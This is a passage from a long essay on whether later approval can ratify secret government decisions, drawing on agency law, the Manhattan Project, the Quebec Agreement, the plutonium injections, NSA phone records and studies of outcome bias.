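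Later disclosure here only completes an approval that citizens have already given in part. It shows them whether officials stayed within the policy that citizens had accepted, and they can then punish the officials or change the policy. If officials hid the policy itself, as they hid the bomb, the public has no earlier approval to complete. Disclosure can still inform people and help them prevent a repetition, but it cannot give them back the chance to say no beforehand.

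Even an open debate can go wrong if the evidence is secret. Chinen describes Gutmann and Thompson's discussion of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration argued publicly for the war, partly using classified information, and the invasion cut the debate short. Its two main claims, about weapons of mass destruction and links to the terrorists who had attacked the United States, turned out to be untrue. Gutmann and Thompson argue that a false or deceptive reason for war damages the justification and calls into question the government's respect for its citizens. Chinen compares this to ordinary agreements, in which people do not really assent if someone coerces them or improperly withholds relevant information. On that view, Congress's vote for war counted for less than it appeared to, even though it came before the invasion.

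### Who decides what to disclose

The political theorist Rahul Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), objects that proposals like Gutmann and Thompson's depend on the good faith of the people they are meant to control. Explaining why a secret is necessary can give part of it away, so the executive has to judge how much explanation is safe. For about half a century, American officials refused requests for even general information about the intelligence budget, saying it would expose sources and methods. In 1943, the War Department would have judged whether Roosevelt could safely announce a large weapons program without describing it.

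Sagar finds the same weakness in review after the fact. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who recommended it, thought that every secret could eventually be published without harm. He admitted that in defence and foreign relations it was hardly possible to set a limit. So officials decide when a secret can be published, and those with something to hide can say that it is too early. They can also destroy the records, as some did during the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, in which American officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua.

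Replacing the officials helps less than one might expect, because a new administration can release what embarrasses its rivals and withhold what embarrasses its friends. Sagar cites an order by President George W. Bush that let a sitting president withhold the papers of earlier ones. Bush issued it shortly before the release of Ronald Reagan's papers, which people expected to contain material on Iran-Contra and on Bush's father, Reagan's vice president.

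Sagar concedes that public pressure has sometimes forced disclosure, as in the Iran-Contra investigation. He concludes that democracies in practice depend on leaks, and therefore on the character of the people who leak. This seems right about many intelligence programs. It applies less well to the atomic bomb, which nobody could have kept secret after its use, but it does apply to less visible parts of the bomb project, such as the Quebec agreement.

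Bruno (2017), one of Thompson's students, suggests a partial remedy in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*. Bruno argues that forcing officials to disclose information is rarely enough, and proposes adversarial procedures in which other people can contest unjustified secrecy. For ratification, this would mean giving someone outside the program access to its files before the vote, so that members would not have to rely mainly on the program's own officials, as they did in 1945.

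### The five conditions

The legal rules and the theorists' arguments together suggest five conditions that later approval has to meet if it is to count as ratification.

| Condition | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The approvers know the facts that would reasonably affect their judgement | Votes for money under a misleading heading; public relief based on an official announcement |
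| Power to refuse | A refusal would change something, at a cost the approvers can bear | Votes in which accepting the result is the only practical choice |
| Timeliness | The approvers decide as soon as the reason for secrecy has passed | Verdicts that officials put off until the result is in or nobody can act on them |
| Entitled approver | The people in whose name officials acted approve, directly or through a body that could have given permission | Private pledges from party leaders; approval on behalf of another country's citizens |
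| The whole act | The approvers accept the decision along with its means, costs and liabilities | Approval of one part that officials treat as approval of the rest |

The knowledge condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Ruth needs to hear about the foundations but does not need the surveyor's notes. To judge the bomb project, members of Congress would have needed to know its cost and likely effects, what its makers knew about the German program, and which alternatives officials had rejected.

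Agency law contains little about the power to refuse, because Ruth can usually say no and leave Daniel to deal with the seller. A public often has no such option, because officials may present it with a fait accompli, an accomplished fact that later deciders must take as given. The closest legal parallels are the rule about approval given to avoid a loss and the standard for shareholders. According to Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine*, shareholders can excuse an agent's disloyal act after full disclosure if their assent is "knowing and uncoerced".

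Officials can meet the timeliness condition without giving anyone the power to refuse, and the reverse. A vote on 7 August 1945 would have been prompt, but it could not have undone the bombing of Hiroshima the day before. The Quebec agreement was three years old when Congress in effect cancelled it, so a late decision can still have force. Timeliness also conflicts with knowledge, since the longer officials have good reason to keep a secret, the less the public can do about it once it comes out. Any government that plans to rely on ratification has to deal with that conflict before it acts.

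The condition about who may approve has several sources. White held that Congress could ratify the duties only because it could have authorized them, and on Roberts's view Congress could not have made Endo's detention lawful however clearly it voted. People also cannot adopt the acts of someone who was never acting for them. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a suit against five companies over an unlawful text message from another firm. The court held that the companies could not have ratified the message because the sender was not their agent. The Army did claim to act for the people living near the Trinity site, so they could have approved the test, though a national majority probably could not have.

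The requirement to approve the whole act still lets someone reasonably accept one wartime decision and reject another. Ruth may buy the house and refuse a car that Daniel ordered the same week, but she cannot refuse the terms on which he got the house. Roosevelt relied on secrecy to build the bomb, so anyone who ratified building it would also have had to accept keeping Congress uninformed.

### Whether a people is like a house buyer

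Ruth decides alone and spends her own money, but a people decides by majority, and the outvoted minority has to live with the result. Shareholders are a closer comparison, because they vote as a group and cannot each inspect the company's books. But a shareholder who loses the vote can sell his shares, whereas a citizen would have to emigrate.

Officials are also less like agents than the comparison implies. Daniel has to follow Ruth's lawful instructions, but voters elect a president partly to use his own judgement, and the Constitution gives him powers that they cannot withdraw before the next election. Bruno argues that representation itself permits some secrecy. If so, a president who keeps a secret may be doing his job, whereas Daniel had no excuse for hiding the surveyor's warning. These differences affect how much officials may do without asking the public, but not what the public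 needs to know if they later ask for its approval.

Using agency law to defend the bombings raises a bigger problem. Ratification makes a bargain valid in contract cases, but DeMott points out that American courts also apply it in cases of wrongful injury, where the injured person is usually the one trying to prove it. If an employer knowingly approves an employee's assault on a customer, the customer can sue the employer as well. The approval makes the employer responsible too, but it doesn't make the assault rightful. This fits the case of the surgeon's patient. A public can make a secret purchase its own by approving it later, but approving acts that kill or injure people can only make it share the blame.

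Someone also has to apply the conditions. If Ruth and Daniel end up in court, a judge can call the surveyor and find out what Daniel left out of his letter. But when Congress approves a secret program, judges may presume that members knew everything, and the officials who ran the program hold the files. Members who want to know what they are approving therefore have to find out before they vote.

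## Did those who approved know what they were approving?

Governments eventually release most of their papers, so anyone can compare what lawmakers heard before a vote with what officials knew. Deciding which gaps matter is harder, because no legislature knows everything about what it approves.

The U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem with shareholders in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). It held that a fact left out of a company's statement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The shareholder need not prove that the fact would have changed the vote. The Court rejected a looser test, which counted any fact a shareholder might consider important, because managers afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivial information.

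Applying this standard to 1946 takes care because Congress never voted on the wartime decisions. A secret with little bearing on the Act could still have been something members needed to know if Truman had asked them to ratify the wartime project.

### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. It referred to the bomb project by its British code name, Tube Alloys, and had five articles. The two countries promised never to use the weapon against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or give others information about it without each other's consent. Churchill gave up any British claim to postwar industrial or commercial benefits beyond what the President considered fair. The last article promised a full exchange of scientific research and set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British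 and one Canadian. The committee would decide how much information the countries shared about building and running large plants.

The consent clause gave Churchill a formal right to refuse the attack on Japan, which no member of Congress had. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) describes how the British representative in Washington warned London on 30 April 1945 that the Americans would soon need Britain's views on using the bomb. Churchill and his minister for the project discussed the proper form for giving consent, and Churchill initialled the consent on 1 July. Stimson and Bush, who had briefed the seven congressional leaders in 1944, were two of the American members of the Combined Policy Committee.

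Britain expected the partnership to outlast the war. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department paper by Arneson, reports that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat until both sides ended it. In November 1945, the month McMahon's committee began its hearings, Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". The British then asked for help with building plutonium reactors. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic scientific information. In a May 1946 letter published by the U.S. State Department (1946), Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson told Truman that the Canadian prime minister had avoided saying what he thought the phrase meant.

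While the senators were writing the section of the Act on sharing information with other nations, the administration was arguing with two allies about what it had already promised to share. The senators knew nothing about the dispute. The American negotiators had worried that the United Nations Charter might require them to register a revised agreement, which could make it public.

### How the senators found out

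Six months after the Act became law, officials were still undecided about telling Congress. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) record Acheson promising to warn the British and Canadians "if it became necessary" to inform the appropriate committees. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy received an oral summary in May 1947. In September, Navy Secretary James Forrestal asked whether the "alleged" agreement still bound the country. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1947), a State Department official answered that the department accepted the agreement as valid but had never decided whether it still applied.

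Two senators who had helped write the Act, Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper of Iowa, objected strongly to the consent clause. In November 1947 they discussed it with Robert Lovett, who had succeeded Acheson as under secretary. Lovett wanted to scrap the clause and move most of Britain's uranium to North America. Forrestal recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Vandenberg said he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if Lovett failed. Even Forrestal, by then secretary of defense, had the agreement's terms slightly wrong. He wrote that the United States needed Canada's consent as well as Britain's, but the agreement did not require Canada's.

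The three governments ended the consent clause in January 1948 through an informal arrangement called a modus vivendi. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, a draft of his testimony to the Joint Committee, Lovett (1948) said this was unlike the "mysterious under-cover arrangements of no definable status" of the war. He also said that it did not need the Senate's approval, and he hoped not to give each member a copy.

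Truman almost restored the clause by accident on 7 December 1950, when he told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. He refused to put the promise in writing. *Memorandum for the Record* (Jessup, 1950) describes this exchange and what happened the next day. Lovett reminded the President's advisers how disturbed the senators had been, and they drafted weaker language for the public communiqué. American officials then got the British to delete the original promise from the copy of the minutes they exchanged. Officials were now taking Congress's objections into account, which they had not done in 1943.

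### McMahon's remark

Churchill, prime minister again, made the agreement public in the House of Commons on 5 April 1954, with President Eisenhower's permission. According to Hansard (1954), the official record of debates, he said he had once shown it to McMahon, who immediately replied, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act."

The remark is weak evidence on its own. McMahon had died in July 1952 and could not confirm it, and Churchill was defending himself against the charge that he had not demanded enough information from the Americans. Hansard for 14 April 1954 dates their conversation to 8 January 1952. By then McMahon had sat on the Joint Committee for five years, and its members had heard about the agreement in 1947 and 1948. He may never have read the text before, but he almost certainly already knew that it existed.

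McMahon's public statement, which Churchill also read out, is more reliable and more cautious. McMahon said that nobody had told him and his colleagues the nature of the wartime agreements when they framed the law, and that they might now rethink the whole situation. Churchill dated the statement to Britain's successful atomic test, but that test took place in October 1952, after McMahon's death, so McMahon must have been commenting on the plans for it.

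If members had known about the agreement in 1946, they would probably have argued over the section on sharing information with other countries. McMahon might have made an exception for Britain and Canada. Vandenberg might have demanded an end to the consent clause first and accepted some sharing in return. The commission, the government monopoly and the Joint Committee would probably have survived. The agreement was material by the shareholders' standard, though no one can say which way it would have moved the vote.

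In the 1954 debate, Churchill said that Attlee, who had been prime minister in 1946, should have confronted the American people with the agreement before the Act passed. Attlee replied that he had no reason to suspect the American government was keeping it from its own senators, and that any blame belonged to the Truman administration. Britain lost the most from Congress's ignorance of the agreement, but Attlee could not have told the senators about it without breaking a promise of secrecy. Churchill had himself asked Truman for permission to publish the agreement, and Truman had urged him not to.

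### Bombs and radiation

The government also kept the number of bombs secret. According to figures it declassified decades later, the stockpile held nine weapons in mid-1946, and not all were ready for use. Even Truman seems to have had no clear idea of the stockpile until April 1947, when David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, briefed him.

Knowing the number of bombs would probably not have changed the Act. A member who thought nine too few might have wanted the commission to produce more, but the Act already let it do so with the President's consent. The government had a good reason to hide the figure from the Soviet Union, since it would have revealed how little the United States could do in a war. The number would have mattered far more to a vote on war plans or the defence budget.

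The senators received bad information about radiation. In his testimony to McMahon's committee on 28 November 1945, printed in the Senate hearings, Groves firmly played down the danger. He said that the bombs had exploded too high to leave lasting radioactivity, that radiation had injured only people exposed at the moment of the explosion, and that these casualties were "relatively small". He said an average person within range would die of radiation only by accident, because blast or heat would usually kill him first. When asked about treatment, he said that a person who received somewhat less than an instantly fatal dose would die without undue suffering, and that doctors called it "a very pleasant way to die".

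Groves had reason to know better. Harry Daghlian, a physicist at Los Alamos, had received a fatal dose of radiation in a laboratory accident that August and had taken more than three weeks to die. On 30 June 1946 the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study of the air war, reported that most medical investigators attributed at least 15 to 20 percent of the deaths in the two cities to radiation. On Groves's lowest estimate for Hiroshima, 70,000 dead and missing, that would be more than 10,000 people. The Senate had already passed the bill, but the House did not vote on it until three weeks later.

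Accurate testimony probably would not have changed the Act, which already required the commission to protect health and set safety standards. If members had been voting on Hiroshima, the facts about radiation would have been central. Groves read the senators part of an account by Father Siemes, a German Jesuit near Hiroshima, who said that some of his fellow priests put the bomb in the same category as poison gas. The Franck Report had made a similar comparison in arguing that Americans probably would not approve of using the bomb. A weapon that kills people over days or weeks looks more like gas than one that kills only by blast and fire. Senators who believed Groves's testimony about radiation therefore had less reason to take the comparison seriously.

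Groves was candid on some points in the same hearing. He told the senators that Hiroshima had been spared earlier bombing because it was "being reserved, as it were, for this", and that the city was not on the list of those warned of attack. A committee judging the decision to use the bomb could have asked many questions about both points.

### The plutonium injections

Doctors working with the Manhattan Project injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how much the body retains, so that the project could use the amount in its workers' urine to estimate how much they had absorbed. In its 1995 final report, President Bill Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments documented 18 such patients in Tennessee, New York, Illinois and California. Doctors injected the first, Ebb Cade, in April 1945. He was a construction worker who had been injured in a car accident near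 the Oak Ridge plants. Another patient was a four-year-old boy.

The committee concluded that, with one possible exception, the doctors had not told patients the injections were an experiment that offered them no medical benefit. Doctors had chosen most of the patients because they expected them to die soon, but some lived for many years. Albert Stevens, a California house painter whose doctors thought he had stomach cancer, turned out to have an ulcer and lived until 1966.

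Seventeen of the 18 injections took place before Truman signed the Act, and the last took place in July 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission was already in charge. In April 1947 a commission official had ordered staff not to release documents about experiments on people that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Most of the patients and their families never learned the truth, and the public did not learn their names until the journalist Eileen Welsome published an investigation in 1993.

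If members of Congress had known about the injections, they would almost certainly still have created the commission. But they might well have added a rule about consent, because the Act directed the commission to support medical and biological research with radioactive materials, and they were handing that work to an organization whose doctors had already misused patients. Standards for medical research were loose in 1946, and some members might have accepted the need to protect workers as a justification for the injections. Even so, it's hard to believe nobody would have asked for a rule.

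The injections were plainly material to ratification of the wartime project. Anyone who approves a whole project accepts its means, and the injections were among them. A member could have thought the bomb worth building and still refused to approve what the doctors had done. Since neither the Act nor the Smyth Report mentioned the experiments, no vote for the Act can count as approval of them.

### Britain's own bomb

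Secrecy went further within the British government than in Washington. *The Nuclear Certificate*, an essay published by the British Academy, notes that, until Attlee became prime minister in 1945, no Cabinet or Cabinet committee had taken part in any nuclear decision. Churchill treated the subject as his own and declined to consult even the ministers in charge of the armed services.

Attlee involved only slightly more people in the decision. On 8 January 1947 he and five other ministers, meeting as the committee GEN 163, decided that Britain should develop its own atomic bomb. He did not consult the full Cabinet, and he left out Hugh Dalton, the chancellor of the exchequer, and Stafford Cripps, the president of the Board of Trade, who had both objected to the cost of an earlier stage of the program.

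Parliament found out sixteen months later, from one sentence in an answer by the minister of defence, A. V. Alexander. On 12 May 1948 a Labour member, George Jeger, asked him whether he was satisfied with progress on the most modern weapons. Alexander replied that research had the highest priority and that "all types of modern weapons, including atomic weapons, are being developed". When Jeger asked for more information, Alexander said that giving any would not be in the public interest.

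Alexander's answer was true, and it made the bomb a shallow secret, since any attentive citizen could now know that Britain was developing one. But he presented the program as already under way, and nobody moved to approve or reject it. He did not say that six ministers had made the decision, or when, or what it would cost. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was surprised to find that Attlee's government had spent close to £100 million on the bomb without Parliament noticing.

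The cost was probably the most important missing fact. Britain was short of money and still rationing bread when Alexander spoke. Of the ministers who had known about the expense, the two responsible for finance and trade had worried about it most. Parliament would quite possibly have voted for the bomb anyway, because the Conservatives wanted one and most Labour members supported their leaders on defence. The cost still mattered, but this likely support is a reason to think that Attlee could have asked for a vote.

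His defenders could argue, with some force after May 1948, that members had enough information to demand a debate themselves. But Alexander had just refused to answer the obvious follow-up question, so their silence is poor evidence of consent. Even Churchill, who disclosed the Quebec Agreement in 1954, would release later documents only if "responsible quarters" asked. Sydney Silverman, a Labour member, replied that many people without influence in such quarters were also entitled to know what the government had done in their name.

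### The telephone records

An American court has had to decide whether legislators can approve a secret program that most of them do not understand. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 counterterrorism law, let the government obtain business records relevant to an authorized investigation. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, accepted the government's claim that nearly all Americans' telephone records were relevant. The National Security Agency collected them in bulk. The records showed which numbers called each other, when and for how long, but not what people said.

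Congress extended Section 215 in 2010 and 2011 without changing it. In June 2013 newspapers published a secret court order that the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked, and the American Civil Liberties Union sued. The government argued that Congress had ratified the program by extending the law. Courts generally presume that legislators who re-enact a law know and accept how courts and agencies have interpreted it. A trial judge accepted the government's argument in December 2013.

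The federal appeals court in New York disagreed in *ACLU v. Clapper*, decided on 7 May 2015. Judge Gerard Lynch's opinion gave two main reasons. First, Congress cannot adopt a reading that the words of a law do not allow, and the court thought "relevant" could not cover everyone's calls. Second, the usual presumption makes sense when an interpretation is public and settled, because members, their staffs, lawyers and voters can all find it and object. But the secret court's reading was classified, and no one outside the government had argued against it there.

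The government pointed out that it had prepared classified briefing papers for members before both votes. But members could read them only in secure rooms and could not discuss them openly, and in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not share the paper with members outside the committee. The appeals court held that Congress could not reasonably have ratified a program that many of its members and the entire public did not know about.

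Clapper set a stricter standard than the 1922 wool case, in which a federal court refused to ask what Congress knew. It is also better suited to secret programs. Presuming that members know the law is a convenient fiction when the law is public, but it becomes a way of inventing consent when the government has hidden its interpretation. Some members did know a good deal, and a legislator who declines to visit the reading room deserves some of the blame, but the court reasoned that briefing some members did not amount to a decision by Congress.

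The court did not order the program to stop, because Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June and Congress was already debating it. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June, and President Barack Obama signed it that day. The law ended bulk collection after a six-month transition. The companies kept the records, and the government had to request them using a specific term, such as a telephone number. Congress also required the government to publish or summarize the secret court's significant opinions.

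An informed Congress might still have approved the program in 2011. In July 2013, seven weeks after the leak, the House voted 217 to 205 against an amendment that would have cut off money for bulk collection. The new law came two years later, after more argument, further disclosures and a court ruling.

### When a fact is material

These cases suggest that a fact is material to a later approval if a reasonable member who knew it would have had a substantial reason to vote differently, attach a condition or demand more information before deciding. This standard does not require proof that the result would have changed. Even with more information, Parliament might have paid for the British bomb and Congress might have kept the telephone program, but their members lacked facts that should have shaped the debate.

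Whether a fact is material therefore depends on the question. The number of bombs mattered little to the choice of a commission, but radiation deaths mattered a great deal to any judgement about Hiroshima.

People's reactions on learning a secret are often the best evidence available. Vandenberg and Hickenlooper wanted the consent clause gone once they knew about it, and Lovett made its removal one of his aims. But people who discover that officials have deceived them may be angrier about the concealment than about the fact itself, and McMahon's reported remark may have been mostly courtesy to Churchill.

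Officials' reasons for hiding a fact can also help show whether it would have mattered to those who approved. The government hid the size of the stockpile from a foreign enemy, so the secrecy is little evidence of what Congress would have thought of the number. The commission official who hid the experiments on patients was worried about public opinion and lawsuits at home. An official who conceals a fact because the approvers might object has judged that it would matter to them, and it is reasonable to hold the government to that judgement.

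## Could they still have refused?

Someone who knows every fact about a decision still has no real say if refusing would change nothing. In 1946, some of the four wartime decisions were much harder to reverse than others, so the power to refuse them also varied.

### What was still open in 1946

Congress could not reverse the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but it could still have condemned them, offered money to the survivors, or forbidden a president to use the bomb first without its consent. It did none of these, though the first two would have put the country's disapproval on record and the third would have bound later presidents.

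The decision to build the bomb was partly reversible. Congress could not recover the two billion dollars or make physicists forget what they had learned, but it could have closed the plants and dismantled the nine weapons in the stockpile. This would have been easy in practice, since Truman had already warned that skilled people were thinking of leaving. The risk was that other countries might build their own bombs, because any large industrial state could start a project.

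Polls suggest that this affected public opinion. In September 1945, 69 percent of Americans told Gallup that developing the bomb had been a good idea. Time later reported that the figure had fallen to 55 percent, while the share who wanted the country to keep making bombs had risen from 61 percent in May 1946 to 70 percent. So at least 15 percent of the public wanted more bombs but would not call developing them a good idea. This is another reason not to read the vote for the Act as approval of Roosevelt's decision.

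Congress could have denied the officials the public's endorsement without closing a single plant. Ruth, the house buyer, can go through with the purchase to avoid a larger loss and still pursue Daniel for exceeding his instructions. Congress could likewise have taken over the plants and resolved, in the same week, that Roosevelt should have told more than seven of its members. The excuse that by 1946 there was nothing left to vote on is therefore weak, even for the bombings.

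Congress could refuse the promises to Britain outright, and in effect it did, without knowing they existed. The form of postwar control was the most open question, as critics showed by defeating the War Department's bill. One possible form would have ended the American monopoly.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 the State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a plan for international control. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Oppenheimer was its main author and it expressed Bush and Conant's basic philosophy. An international authority would do all the dangerous work, from mining uranium to producing material suitable for bombs. Time's *Faces to the Sun* explains that this would help inspectors, because any nation's entry into the authority's field would itself be a clear warning. The authority would also spread its stocks and plants among countries, so that no nation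 could gain much by seizing those on its own territory.

The authority would take control of raw materials first, then industrial production, and finally explosives. The report, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, left the United States free to decide how long to keep making bombs in the meantime.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The Senate had passed the McMahon bill two weeks earlier, but the House had not yet voted. In the speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch told the delegates to choose between "the quick and the dead". Australia's foreign minister relayed the terms to his government in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. Once a system of control was working, with punishments for violators, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones under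 a treaty, and give the proposed international authority its full technical knowledge.

Baruch also insisted that no great power be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The Soviet government wanted the order reversed, with the bomb banned and existing weapons destroyed before any system of control began. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls the plan revolutionary and records that it failed.

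The plan shows that the American public had only a partial power to refuse in 1946. Americans could have given up their own bombs, but they could not establish international control without Soviet agreement, and Stalin may not have wanted it on any terms. Giving up the bombs unilaterally would have meant trusting the Soviet Union not to build its own, and most members of Congress would have thought that risk unacceptable. They may have been right, though the risk was probably lower in 1946, when the United States had nine weapons and no nuclear rival, than at any time since.

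The wartime decisions had also narrowed the choice. The Franck Report had warned in June 1945 that a surprise attack would make an arms race much harder to prevent. Nobody can show that a demonstration or an early approach to Moscow would have produced a treaty, and the Soviet documents give reason to doubt it. But the government had decided against both, which could only have made international control harder to get for the Americans who sought it in 1946.

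### The hydrogen bomb

If the Atomic Energy Act had given the public control of nuclear weapons, Americans should have had more say over the next weapon than over the first. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and Truman announced in September that the United States had detected it. Some officials and scientists then pressed for a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and could be built to almost any power.

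The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether the Commission was doing enough for the country's defence. The committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949 and heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department's counsellor, among others. Its report opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six of the eight members present, including Oppenheimer and Conant, thought the United States should never produce it. In a separate statement, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi urged the President to tell the American public and the world that it was "wrong on fundamental ethical principles" to begin developing such a weapon.

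Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* credits Oppenheimer with suggesting a negotiated ban on research, though it was Fermi and Rabi who proposed inviting other nations to pledge not to develop the weapon. It also describes his practical objection that developing a possibly unworkable bomb would take resources from the atomic bombs already deterring the Soviet Union. All the committee's members wanted the government to declassify enough about the weapon to state its policy publicly, which would have let Americans debate the weapon before the President decided.

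The government kept the debate as secret as it could. Senator Edwin Johnson, who had sponsored the War Department's bill in 1945, let slip on television in November that scientists were working on a much larger bomb, and the press eventually noticed. Inside the government, the main pressure from Congress was for the weapon. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the commission in these years, describes an alliance between the military and members of Congress. McMahon, who now chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, urged Truman to go ahead.

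On 31 January 1950 Truman met three advisers for about seven minutes and decided to proceed. He announced that day that he had directed the commission to continue its work on "all forms of atomic weapons, including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb". By saying "continue", he made a disputed decision sound like ongoing work, much as the British defence minister had in his answer to Parliament in 1948.

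This was still a large improvement on the Manhattan Project. Eighteen members of Congress had a legal right to know about the debate, whereas the Secretary of War had picked the seven who were told about the Manhattan Project. The public heard of the hydrogen bomb nearly three years before the first full test of a thermonuclear device in November 1952, and Congress could have refused the money knowing what it was for.

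The public could now refuse, but it did not know how strongly the government's own scientific advisers had objected, which was the information it most needed to use that power well. The committee's report stayed secret until the 1970s, so a citizen who wrote to his senator in February 1950 to oppose the bomb could not tell him that the commission's advisers had unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build it.

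### Judging a decision by its result

If Congress had held an honest vote on the wartime project in October 1945, two months after Japan surrendered, and passed it easily, members might have been approving the victory more than the decision.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people make this mistake even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases and rated each decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a heart operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70 but killed 8 percent of patients. His doctor decided to go ahead. The same students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they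 read that the man died.

Across all the matched cases, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 points higher than those that turned out badly. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they too gave higher scores to decisions that turned out well.

Another experiment used gambles, where there was clearly nothing further to know. Forty students rated a man who gave up a certain $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300, on a scale from −30 to 30. His average rating was 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing. In the last experiment, 111 students considered whether to let a classmate choose between decks of cards for both of them. When the classmate had tried an unknown deck first and won twice, 13 students became more willing to let him decide again and one became less willing. When he had lost twice, three became more willing and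 12 less. This result probably matters most for politics, because it concerns whom people trust with the next decision.

The original samples were small, but the effect has held up. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam et al., 2023) repeated the heart operation case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Even among the 44 people who said outcomes should not count, ratings were higher after a success. The study used a single case, and no group read about the decision without an ending, so it cannot show whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it.

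Japan surrendered within days of the atomic bombings in 1945. In 2005, 80 percent of Americans believed the bombs had saved American lives by shortening the war (Gallup 2005). If Japan had fought on until an invasion, the order to drop the bombs would probably have looked much worse to them, even though the reasons for giving it would have been the same.

Baron and Hershey add that if judges do not know what the decision-maker knew, the result is reasonable evidence of how well he chose, especially if he has a motive to deceive them. Americans in August 1945 had not seen the estimates Truman had seen, and the surrender was one of the few relevant facts that the government did not control. It made sense for them to rely on it. But because they did, their approval revealed little about whether the decision had been sound, and nothing about whether Truman and his advisers had been entitled to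 make it alone.

### Getting used to what has happened

People may also come to like a policy better simply because it is now in force. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies that compared opinions just before and just after a change took effect. The first concerned San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. Laurin surveyed 29 residents before the ban and 50 in the following week, and the second group viewed the ban more favourably, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*.

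The second study concerned Ontario's 2015 ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Laurin asked smokers how much of their smoking they did in those places, then asked again two days before or two days after the ban. The 127 asked before the ban gave about the same figures as they had earlier. The 121 asked after it remembered smoking less in those places than they had first reported. They had apparently adjusted their memories to make the loss feel smaller.

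In the third study, 621 Americans gave their views of Donald Trump in December 2016, mid-January 2017 and the three days after his inauguration. After the inauguration, people were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about him as more negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018) notes that the shift appeared even among people who had preferred another candidate or thought he had performed badly at the inauguration. The association's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that it also appeared whether or not people had recently learned anything that changed their opinion, so new information is an unlikely explanation.

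These effects are modest. The first sample was tiny, the surveys covered days or weeks, and becoming slightly more positive falls well short of approval. Laurin notes that people often go on disliking the status quo. The policies she studied were also public beforehand, whereas Americans in 1945 had no earlier opinion of the atomic bomb to revise. The studies cannot show how much of the support for the bomb arose because it was already an accomplished fact.

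Two earlier experiments bear more directly on the power to refuse. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. One group also read that the change would definitely happen, and another that it would happen if a majority of officials voted for it, which was likely. Compared with students who heard nothing about a change in the law, the first group liked lower limits more and the second liked them less, although the second difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Both effects were clear among students who drove often. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, which tested 258 Americans' views of a ban on using phones while driving, but only when the ban would apply in the United States rather than India.

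So people seem to accept what they cannot change and resist what they still might. This is a reason to discount approval of a decision already carried out. But asking people beforehand doesn't reliably reveal their true view either, because those who can still stop a policy may overstate their dislike of it. A defender of Roosevelt could say that an open vote in 1942 would also have been distorted, in the other direction. The vote would still have been a better basis for authority, because it would have let people prevent the policy, even if they were overreacting.

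### Eighty years of polls

In August 1945, the week after the bombing of Nagasaki, Gallup asked Americans, "Do you approve or disapprove of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities?" From 1990 it reminded people of the events and asked whether, looking back, they would "approve or disapprove of using the atomic bomb on Japanese cities in 1945". Pew Research Center (2025) gave the same reminder and asked whether "using the atomic bomb on Japanese cities in 1945 was justified" or not. The last column of the table leaves out people who gave no view.

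| Date | Poll | Approve / justified | Disapprove / not justified | No opinion or not sure | Approval among those with a view |
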